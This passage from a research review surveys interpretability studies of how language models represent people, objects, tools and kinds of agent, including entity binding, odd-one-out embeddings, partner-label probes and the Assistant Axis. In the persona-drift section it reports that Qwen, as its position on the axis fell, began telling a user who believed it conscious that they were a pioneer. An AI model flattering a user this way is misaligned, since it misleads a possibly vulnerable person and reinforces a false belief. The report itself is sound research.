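None of the five methods that used labelled examples could change a city's country without also affecting its language, or its latitude without its longitude. Country and language go together in most text, so a model gains little by storing them separately. But latitude and longitude are only weakly related, so this can't be the whole explanation. One difference from country and language is that latitude and longitude both take the same kinds of number as answers. Language and continent could be separated. Separation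 improved with depth. When a city's country was changed, the share of other attributes left unchanged rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

This test gives little evidence about whether the model has a category of persons, because each patch copies from one laureate to another and both are persons. Researchers could test for one by patching a city into a prompt about Rutherford and checking whether the model starts to describe him as a place. They would need different questions, since a city has no gender or year of birth.

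### Keeping two strangers apart

Suppose that a text says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If someone asks where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". Its weights contain nothing that links this Bob to Thailand, so the link has to be in the activations for the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model attaches matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the name and the country:

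$$h_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c_k$$

Here f and g represent what the word means, and the vectors b and c represent the tag for pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

In a made-up version, each activation has two numbers. The first identifies the word and the second is the tag. Adding 1 to the tag for France and subtracting 1 from the tag for Thailand swaps the two countries without changing what either word means. Feng and Steinhardt did the equivalent in LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model, and the last column gives the share of answers about the second person that still matched the text.

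| Change | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Where does Bob live? | LLaMA's answers that match the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (7, 1) | (5, 2) | (9, 2) | Bangkok | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | (3, 1) | (7, 2) | (5, 2) | (9, 1) | Paris | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | (3, 2) | (7, 1) | (5, 1) | (9, 2) | Paris | 1% |
| Swap both | (3, 2) | (7, 2) | (5, 1) | (9, 1) | Bangkok | 99% |

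With two possible answers, a confused model would be right about half the time, so scores of 1 and 3 per cent mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The recovery in the last row is better evidence that the tags work by matching, because two damaging changes would otherwise be unlikely to cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The researchers estimated the real vectors by averaging over 500 other examples, so the tags don't depend on particular names or countries.

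The tags are not specific to people either. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three people and three countries with tags estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the same task, 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 31 per cent with random vectors. Guessing would give 33 per cent. LLaMA therefore seems to link people to their countries in much the same way as it links shapes to their colours. Of the tasks, one based on biographies gave the lowest accuracy, 47 per cent, perhaps because its attributes were several tokens long.

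Matching tags are not the only way to bind facts to people. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, and most of their experiments involved only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 pairs in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. One of their examples combines these two lists:

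| Place in list | Original text | Text that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question after the original text is what Tim loves, and the question after the other text is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the last token's activation from the run on the other text into the run on the original. The model's answer then shows which of three mechanisms it uses. If the activation makes the model look in second place, it will answer "jam". If the activation makes the model look for whatever goes with Ann, it will answer "ale". If the activation points directly to "pie", the model will answer "pie".

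All three mechanisms contributed. For people at the beginning or end of a list of 20, the models relied mainly on position in the list. For people in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Many of the remaining answers were from neighbouring pairs. A description combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. In a story with a large cast, a model may therefore confuse one minor character with another who appeared nearby, even if it represents each of them well separately.

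### What a chat model represents about its user

Users often reveal a good deal about themselves without giving their names. Yida Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that linear probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat version of Llama 2. They trained the probes on artificial conversations in which a language model played users with known attributes. They also steered the chat model along directions for these attributes, which changed its answers, so the model uses this information when it answers.

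Artificial users may be easier to classify than real ones, because a language model that plays a retired person is likely to mention grandchildren and pensions. A probe could then pick up the topic of the conversation instead of anything about the user. One way to check would be to have a 20-year-old ask for a birthday present for her 84-year-old grandmother. If the model binds the age to the right person, a probe for the user's age should still indicate someone young. (Whether the model represents its partner as a human or as another AI system is a separate question from what attributes it assigns to that partner.)

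### Individuals without a category?

These experiments provide evidence that models represent many individuals and attributes, but none isolates a general category of persons. The features for known names respond to songs and cities as well as players, and the tags that distinguish Alice from Bob also work for shapes. The closest candidate is a feature for first names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which helps activate the features for unfamiliar names. But this feature could miss "the woman who fixed our sink", and it might respond to a hurricane called Katrina.

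This is only weak evidence that the models lack such a category, because the experiments were poorly suited to finding one. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, which excluded any feature that applied only to people. Huang and colleagues compared laureates only with other laureates.

A model could also represent the category of persons as a shared set of attributes instead of a single feature. A laureate, a stranger in a story and a user all have an age and a gender. If the direction that changes a laureate's gender also changed the stranger's and the user's, the model would be representing all three as the same kind of thing. Researchers should also be able to check whether the direction has any effect on a city. None of these studies made that comparison.

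## How do models represent objects, and do they have a category of tools?

A hammer resembles a mallet in both shape and use, so a model that treats the two alike may be relying on either. Most research on objects starts from the broader question of which properties lead a model to treat two objects as similar. Much of it uses the same set of objects and the same simple task, which researchers first gave to people.

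### Finding the odd one out

The THINGS database contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three of these objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. Participants aren't told which property to compare, so colour, shape, material and use can all count, and which of these matter for any two objects depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as foods if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

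There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the human data cover less than half a per cent of them. A method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) predicts the rest. It gives each object a list of numbers x, none of them negative, and models the probability that a participant keeps objects i and j together and rejects k:

$$p(i,j \text{ together}) = \frac{e^{\,x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{\,x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{\,x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{\,x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

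Suppose the dimensions stand for food, drink and furniture. With invented numbers, tomato is (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 2, 0), wine (0.5, 2, 0) and table (0, 0, 2).

| Third object | tomato · milk | tomato · third | milk · third | Most likely odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 2 | 0 | 0 | table (79%) |
| wine | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | tomato (90%) |

The dot product of tomato and milk is 2 in both rows, but the chance that a participant keeps them together falls from 79 to 7 per cent when wine replaces the table. To fit the numbers, the method starts from random values and reduces

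$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \log p(\text{observed choice}) \;+\; \lambda \sum |x|$$

If a participant rejects the tomato from the triplet of tomato, milk and wine, the first sum grows by only 0.11. If the participant rejects the wine, the sum grows by 2.6, and the method changes the numbers to make tomato and milk more similar. The second sum pushes most of the numbers to zero.

That penalty also affects what the dimensions mean. The predictions depend only on dot products, and rotating all the lists together doesn't change those, so the choices alone don't determine whether a dimension represents food or a mixture of food and furniture. Banning negative numbers and penalising large ones favours dimensions on which a few objects score high and the rest score zero, which makes the dimensions easier to label.

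### Sixty-six dimensions from two models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. GPT-3.5, which accepts only text, received the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini, which also accepts images, received photographs. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that 12,340 people had judged online.

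The researchers fitted a separate embedding for each model. They kept 66 dimensions because the human embedding had 66 and adding more hardly improved the predictions, so the matching number reflects their choice and is not a finding.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
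| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | |
| Dimensions per object that suffice for 95–99% of the performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Ten of the researchers looked at the 12 objects that scored highest on each dimension and suggested a word or two to label it, and the lead authors chose the name. People and both models have dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. GPT-3.5 divides some of these more finely, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for fruit and vegetables. People have dimensions for white, red and black, which both models lack, although Gemini has several for shape and texture. When the researchers ran SPoSE on random vectors, they could not interpret the resulting dimensions, so the method doesn't produce meaningful ones from just any data.

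A model can have information about a property even if none of its dimensions reflects it. In one triplet where people had chosen by colour, GPT-3.5 made the same choice once prompted to focus on "red" or colour. The dimensions describe what a model relies on when the prompt doesn't specify a property.

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of four people viewing photographs of natural scenes. In areas that respond selectively to bodies, faces and places, the similarities in Gemini's embedding matched those in brain activity better than GPT-3.5's did. Across the brain, GPT-3.5 reached about 60 per cent of the human embedding's score and Gemini about 85 per cent. The researchers used CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, to estimate where each photograph would fall on the 66 dimensions, rather than having the models judge the photographs. The brain scans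 were therefore compared with a version of each embedding rebuilt from CLIP's features. CLIP's own embedding matched brain activity less well than Gemini's, so CLIP can't account for the whole result.

### Do the answers reflect the activations?

The researchers derived all these dimensions from the models' answers rather than their activations, partly because outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-3.5 or Gemini. For two open models, they compared both sources on 48 objects. The similarities between objects implied by the answers correlated with those in the activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images. Qwen2-VL's answers were much closer to human judgements (0.70) than its activations were (0.42), while Llama's answers and activations were about equally close (0.51 and 0.49).

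The gap for Qwen2-VL may partly arise because the researchers took its activations from the last layer of the part that processes images, whereas its answers also depend on the language model that follows. For Llama, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a description. Other layers might have agreed better with the answers. Llama's activations do yield dimensions that people can interpret, including ones for colour and spatial arrangement when the researchers used captions of particular photographs instead of general descriptions.

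Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, also relied on models' answers, because no one knows which activations would allow a fair comparison across many kinds of model. They asked each of 77 open models about 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. The 128 objects came from THINGS, and the models were given only their names. The researchers built an embedding from each model's answers, then measured how closely it matched the human embedding after rotating, shifting and rescaling it for the best fit.

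The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This may be partly because a base model is worse at answering questions of this form, whatever its activations contain. Larger models also did better, but size had no separate effect once the analysis included other factors, such as layer width. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors, also scored high, which suggests that much of the human similarity structure is present in word statistics. Some open models scored higher than the far more capable GPT-5.4.

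Training on images did not help. With other factors held constant, models trained on images scored slightly lower, although the sample contained few of them. This seems to conflict with Gemini's advantage over GPT-3.5, but that advantage may come more from the photographs Gemini was given than from its training. Du and colleagues gave Gemini photographs, as people had been given, whereas Studdiford and colleagues gave every model words.

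### What vision networks group together

Researchers have read activations more directly in networks that classify images. These networks can't answer questions, so researchers find the two most similar activations in a triplet and count the remaining object as the network's choice of odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) did this for a wide range of networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. A network's accuracy in classifying the standard ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to how often its choices matched people's (the correlation was 0.099). Larger networks matched people's choices no more often than smaller ones. The training data and the training objective mattered much more.

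The researchers then fitted a linear transformation of the activations to human choices and tested it on new objects. With this transformation, the best networks, trained on captioned images or a very large labelled collection, matched 60 to 61.5 per cent of human choices, where the maximum possible was about 67 per cent. Animals and food were easy to recover from the activations, but sports equipment was harder, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet.

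In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) examined one image classifier, VGG-16, in more detail. They computed its choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs and fitted an embedding with a relative of SPoSE. This gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, such as "food-related". People's dimensions were mainly semantic, while visual and mixed dimensions were much more common in VGG-16 and four other networks. CLIP had a weaker visual bias than the other networks.

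Even dimensions that appear to match can differ. Cages and mesh scored high on VGG-16's animal dimension, while some photographs of animals scored low. Photographs of cages often include animals, which may explain the high scores. The label "animal" was based on the highest-scoring photographs, so it had the same weakness as the label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Mahner and colleagues also altered the colour, shape and background of objects and found that scores on the expected dimensions rose or fell. Because these tests changed the images rather than the activations, they show what drives a dimension but not whether the network needs it to classify objects.

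### Tools by look and tools by use

All three embeddings in the study by Du and colleagues contain at least one dimension that resembles a category of tools.

| Source of the choices | Closest label to "tool" | Other labels that suggest a use |
|---|---|---|
| People | tools/elongated | construction-/craftsman-related, measurement-related |
| GPT-3.5 | hand tool-related | fastening-/stabilizing-related, protective/medical-related |
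| Gemini | handtool-related/metallic | construction-/craftsman-related, medical care-related |

The human and Gemini labels combine tools with a shape or a material. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses the human label, listing "tools or elongated" among the dimensions it takes from human judgements. Most hand tools have a handle, so a long shape and a use in the hand usually occur together. A triplet such as screwdriver, toothbrush and electric drill would separate them, because someone judging by shape should pick the drill as the odd one out, while someone judging by use should pick the toothbrush.

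GPT-3.5's label refers only to use, but its prompts contained descriptions from WordNet, Google or Wikipedia. A description of a hammer is likely to include "tool" or "used for striking", so GPT-3.5 could have grouped hammers with saws by matching words in the prompt. Prompting it with only the objects' names would have ruled this out.

"Tool" was also one of the 18 categories in the sorting test, along with "weapon" and "office supply". Du and colleagues assigned each object to the category whose members' average was nearest, but they report a single accuracy for all 18 categories. They left out every object that THINGS lists in more than one category. This would exclude an axe if it counted as both a tool and a weapon, and use matters most for such objects.

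Sports equipment provides indirect evidence about whether models group objects by use. A ball and a racket look different, but people group them because they belong to the same activity. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, networks trained on captioned images or the very large labelled collection recovered the sports dimension much better than the other networks. Captions can mention what an object is for, so a network could learn to group objects by use from them. But balls and rackets also appear in the same photographs, as cages and animals do, and the study didn't separate the effect of shared use from that of appearing together.

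### Comparing a network with the brain

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, built a network that forms an explicit code for each category. The first of its two modules takes the features of an image and outputs whether the image belongs to a given category. The second takes the category's code, a list of 20 numbers called the concept vector, and turns it into signals that strengthen or weaken the features in the first module. Given the vector for "apple", the network detects apples. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the concept vectors, so the researchers don't have to design the vectors.

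They trained 30 such networks on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and compared the concept vectors with an earlier human embedding from THINGS, which had 49 dimensions, including "metal/tool". They then found the dimension in each network that correlated best with "metal/tool", and the correlation was statistically significant in nearly all 30.

This result is weak evidence. With the 334 objects in the comparison, a correlation of about 0.1 is statistically significant, and any of a network's 20 dimensions could provide the match. If the dimensions were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of matching, about 64 per cent of networks would have at least one match by chance. The human dimension also mixes tools with metal, so a network could match it by detecting shiny surfaces. When the researchers trained the design on a smaller set of images, some of the concepts it grouped shared a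 shape (snakes and worms), a colour (sweet peppers and sunflowers) or a setting (palm trees and the sea).

Guo and colleagues then used brain scans of 26 people naming pictures of 32 animals, 35 small objects that people handle and 28 large objects that they don't. They compared the similarities between concept vectors with the similarities between activity patterns in a brain region involved in recognising objects. After they controlled for the image features that the network received, the average correlation was 0.04. This is close to the human embedding's 0.056, but both are well below 0.25, roughly the highest correlation possible given the noise in the scans.

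This agreement doesn't establish that the networks separate tools from other artefacts. The analysis pooled all 95 objects, and a difference between animals and artefacts alone could produce a positive correlation. Repeating the analysis on only the 63 artefacts would show whether the small objects form a separate group. Even then, size might explain the result, because everything people could handle was small and everything else was large. Including large objects that people use by hand, such as ladders and wheelbarrows, would help to separate the effect of size from that of handling.

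### Use and grasp in language models

Evidence about how language models represent tools seems scarce. Work on "tool" representations usually concerns software. *Structured but Silent* (2026), for example, discusses probes that use a model's activations to decide when it should call an external program or to detect that it may choose the wrong one. None of the activation studies described so far tests hand tools as a separate category.

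One test would use an object that is only sometimes a tool. Researchers could train a probe to separate tools such as hammers and saws from objects such as vases and statues, then apply it to the word "stone" at the end of "she drove in the tent peg with the stone" and "she drove in the tent peg beside the stone". Both sentences describe the same action, so a higher score in the first would suggest that the model represents the role an object plays. Researchers could then patch the activation from one sentence into the other to test whether the model uses that information.

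Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) examines how language models reason about what objects can be used for, given their materials and shapes. It distinguishes writing accurately about uses from being able to handle objects and learn from doing so. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. They report that models without experience of the physical world failed to recover the features of human concepts that depend on the senses and movement. If the human category of tools depends partly on how things feel and move in the hand, a model trained on text may have only part of it.

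A robotics test is consistent with this. *BLaFA* (2026) measured how well language models could plan a robot hand's use of a tool. Without help, ChatGPT-4.0 named the right type of grasp 13 per cent of the time, although it averaged 51 per cent across all six parts of the plan. When the researchers added structured knowledge about manipulation, its score for grasp type rose to 81 per cent. The low score without help may partly reflect unfamiliar names for grasps, not only ignorance of how people hold tools.

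## Do models represent humans, AI systems and characters as different kinds of agent?

People credit different agents with different kinds of mind. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,400 people to compare 13 entities in pairs, judging for instance which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. The survey covered 18 mental capacities, and the answers formed two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear and joy. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and includes self-control and morality. Metzgar, in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides on her research at Princeton, gives these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

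| Entity | Experience | Agency | Entity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.97 | 1.00 | Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 | Frog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Adult man | 0.91 | 0.95 | God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Girl of 5 years | 0.84 | 0.62 | Fetus of 7 weeks | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Baby of 5 months | 0.71 | 0.17 | Man in a vegetative state | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.63 | 0.48 | Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |
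| | | | Dead woman | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The baby scores high on experience and low on agency, while God scores low on experience and high on agency. The robot's agency score in the slides is probably a mistake. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original study placed the robot between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, which would mean a score between 0.48 and 0.62. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also describes the robot's agency as moderate.

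For most of the other entities, the two scores rise together. The rankings on the two dimensions correlate at about 0.8, whichever score one uses for the robot, so the dimensions differ mainly in how they rank God, the baby and the robot. Other psychologists have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead.

In a newer survey by Ladak and colleagues, 975 people in the United States each rated 13 of 26 entities. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The AI system rated highest for agency, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored about as high as a chicken. Participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but less responsible than a corporation.

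Language models learn from text by people who distinguish between humans, AI systems and characters. A model might apply these distinctions to its conversation partner, to a character it plays or to a character in a text it processes, and it could apply them in one of these cases but not the others.

### A partner called Rebecca or GPT-4

Metzgar studied conversation partners in Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. In 2,000 conversations of five turns each, one copy of the model played a participant and another copy always played the partner. The participant's prompt described the partner either as a human called Gregory or Rebecca or as an AI called ChatGPT or GPT-4. In control conversations, the prompt gave "a human" or "an AI" as a code word for the session.

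The participant's side of the conversation differed with the partner's label on 17 of 23 measures, but did not differ with the code word on any of them. The model asked more questions, used more fillers and referred more often to mental states when its partner was labelled "human", and its language was more polite and more positive when its partner was labelled "AI". In a parallel study, 23 people talked to an AI that was labelled either "human" or "AI". Unlike the model, they referred to mental states more often when it was labelled "AI". The model's pattern is therefore not a simple copy of how people adapt to a partner, although 23 participants are too few to establish what people usually do.

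Metzgar tested whether the label could be decoded from the activations just before the participant replied. She trained one linear probe per layer on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested it on the remaining 400. The best probe identified the label 79.5 per cent of the time, and the average over all 41 layers was 73.6 per cent. The best control probe scored 55.0 per cent. Random guessing on 400 conversations scores between 45 and 55 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so a best score of 55 from 41 control probes is consistent with chance.

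The control rules out the possibility that the probe merely detects the words "a human" or "an AI" in the prompt. But only the real condition contained names, so the probe could have learned to distinguish the names "Rebecca" and "GPT-4". It could also have detected the style of the conversation, because the participant had already produced several turns when Metzgar took the reading, and those addressed to "Rebecca" contained more questions and fillers. Researchers could test whether the activation follows the label or the style by swapping only the label in a finished transcript.

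Metzgar then steered the model toward "human" by adding the probe's weights, or toward "AI" by subtracting them. She did this at the 15 layers with the most accurate probes while the model answered 60 questions. The answers differed between the two directions on 13 of 21 measures. She chose the steering strength from six values, partly by how many measures changed, so 13 is probably too high. Better evidence is that 11 of the 13 differences went the same way as those the labels had produced.

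Even so, the direction might separate casual from formal language rather than human from AI. In one example, the model was asked how to tell a neighbour to be quieter. Steering towards "human" produced an answer full of stage directions for smiling, giggling and blushing. Steering towards "AI" produced a numbered list much like the model's unsteered answer.

### What does the partner direction contain?

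Metzgar tried to answer this by comparing the probe's weights with directions for particular topics. She built each topic's direction from 40 prompts about a human and 40 matching prompts about an AI. In one pair for emotions, a human takes a deep breath to calm down and an AI runs a cooldown routine. Biology served as a control. In one of its pairs, a human's cells divide to repair a wound and an AI's subroutines replicate to repair a damaged module. The probe's weights aligned more closely with the directions for all ten mental topics than with those for biology or a second control, about round and angular shapes.

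She also built directions for formality, expertise and helpfulness, and each was statistically indistinguishable from one of the two controls. That counts against the idea that the probe detects only tone. But the prompts for informality describe it in formal prose ("Think about someone sending three short messages in a row"), so the resulting direction may not capture the tone of an answer that includes giggling. Comparing a probe's weights with differences between averages also assumes a particular way of measuring angles, as Yao and colleagues pointed out.

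Metzgar also gave the 2007 survey to the base model. Its answers formed two factors too, but these did not correspond to experience and agency. Across the 13 entities, the first factor correlated with neither human dimension. The second correlated with experience at 0.72 and with agency at 0.50, though the correlation with agency was not statistically significant. Metzgar calls this a partial match. Because the human dimensions correlate so strongly over these entities, a single scale of "how much mind" each entity has could produce it. She used the chat model for the conversations, so the survey results can't show what information the partner probe was picking up.

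No one seems to have published a replication of the probes. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* uses the same kind of conversation with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose activations outsiders can't read. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interlocutor awareness" for a model's general ability to identify its partner and adapt to it.

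There is better evidence that activations carry information about who wrote a text, even without any label. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in a sentence or two and compared the results with the BBC's own summaries. They trained a linear classifier on each summary's activations, averaged over its tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier ranked a random machine-written summary above a random human one 99 per cent of the time, without access to the article. A score based on how predictable each summary was to the model did no better than guessing.

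The human summaries all came from the BBC, so the classifier may have learned its house style, and the test doesn't show that the model uses the information. Still, the result suggests a problem with Metzgar's design, because her "human" partners all wrote like Llama 2, so their writing didn't match their label. Real human partners might produce a clearer difference in the activations, or one that depends mostly on their writing.

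### Two hundred and seventy-five roles

A chat model also plays an agent itself. After pretraining, it is trained to write as one character, the helpful AI Assistant, but it can play other characters when prompted. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared such characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, some human (gamer, lawyer) and some not (ghost, whale, hive). For each role, they wrote five prompts telling the model to play it and combined these with 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. They discarded the last group and averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining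 responses to get a role vector. Roles with enough responses of both remaining kinds got two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. These are some of the roles at the two ends of the first three:

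| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard / engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster / evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith / interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second | chef, bartender, playwright / synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore / procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur, fool |
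| Third | archaeologist, collector, composer / teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath / hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger / robot, mathematician, virus |

Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector lined up with a component and correlated these values between models, because activations from different models can't be compared number by number. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

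The models' default character is 3 per cent of the way in from one end of the range on the first component, and near the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as a measure of how much a character resembles the Assistant. To measure this resemblance more directly, they subtracted the average activation for fully played roles from the average for the default character, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models.

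The three models agree strikingly well on the first component, but they had the same roles, prompts and questions. When the researchers fed responses from the chat version of Gemma to the base version, which has had no training to be an Assistant, the components were nearly identical. They infer that the models acquire these dimensions from ordinary text. The result also means that the first component can appear when a model is only reading the responses, without playing a character, so it may partly reflect the difference between sober explanation and theatrical prose.

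### Hermits and whales

The Assistant Axis has human roles at both ends, so it does not run from human to non-human. Consultants and tutors are at the end nearest the Assistant, while hermits, pilgrims and actors are at the far end with ghosts and whales. On the dimensions of the 2007 survey, a hermit and a consultant should be close together, since both are adults with full experience and agency.

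That doesn't mean the models lack the distinction. Suppose that four role vectors have these invented values:

| Role | Vector |
|---|---|
| consultant | (3, 1) |
| software agent | (3, −1) |
| hermit | (−3, 1) |
| whale | (−3, −1) |

The first number has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1, so the first principal component is the first number. It accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and gives the hermit and the whale the same score, yet the sign of the second number separates humans from non-humans perfectly. The order of the components depends on which differences are largest among the chosen roles, so a model could have a clear category of humans that accounts for little of the variance. A fairer test would be to train a probe on some of the human and non-human roles and see whether it can classify the rest.

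The second component in Qwen and Llama may hint at such a category. Lu and colleagues describe it as running from collective to individual, with swarms, hives and egregores (group spirits in occult writing) at one end and teenagers and amateurs at the other. But the roles listed at the individual end are all human, and most of those at the collective end aren't. Testing roles such as a human committee and a solitary whale would help show whether the component separates collectives from individuals or humans from non-humans.

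Steering experiments give another reason not to treat the axis as a measure of how human a character is. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally adopted while still describing themselves as AI systems. They then steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" All three models gave up the AI identity more often, but Qwen mostly replaced it with human characters, including an economist born in São Paulo, while Gemma mostly produced non-human ones and Llama produced both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

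The researchers also took the axis from chat models and used it to steer base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers also became more agreeable. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant grew mainly out of helpful human characters and that its association with being an AI came later. If so, at this level the models don't represent an AI assistant as a separate kind of agent so much as a variant of a human professional. (What a model's "I" refers to, such as its weights or the current conversation, can also change with training, as Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found from models' choices.)

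Role vectors come from responses a model writes while playing a role. The vector for "whale", for example, comes from answers to questions about colleagues and credit, written as if by a whale. The model may represent a whale quite differently when it reads about one washed up on a beach, and Lu et al. didn't compare the two.

### Drift in conversation

The character a chat model plays can change without anyone asking for a new role. Lu and colleagues had three other language models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three chat models stayed close to their usual position on the Assistant Axis when the conversation was about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The researchers call this persona drift.

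The measurements fit an immediate response to the user's latest message better than a gradual wearing away of the character. The content of that message alone predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the position high. Emotional confessions lowered it, as did demands that the model describe its own experience or write in a particular voice. The movement over several turns may therefore come largely from the user's messages becoming more personal or philosophical, though those messages also depend on what the model has already written.

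Therapy and coding call for different words, so a model's position on the axis might only reflect the subject of the conversation. In a few selected conversations, the researchers checked whether the position also affects what the model writes. In one, a user grew convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. As Qwen's position on the axis fell, its replies shifted from hedging to telling the user that they were a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the same messages and kept the position from dropping below its usual range, the replies stayed cautious. This is evidence that the position affects the replies, at least in those conversations. However, the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier system or used a reasoning mode.

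### Whose emotion is it?

A model that predicts dialogue must avoid mixing up the speakers' states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps speakers' emotions separate. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each a random emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they extracted four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

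| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

Directions from cells with the same label were very similar, while those from cells with different labels were nearly at right angles. Claude thus has one code for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's, and the codes for the human and the assistant swap at every turn. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" hardly changed the directions. So in this respect the model represents an AI system and a human in the same way, and distinguishes them only by which one is currently speaking.

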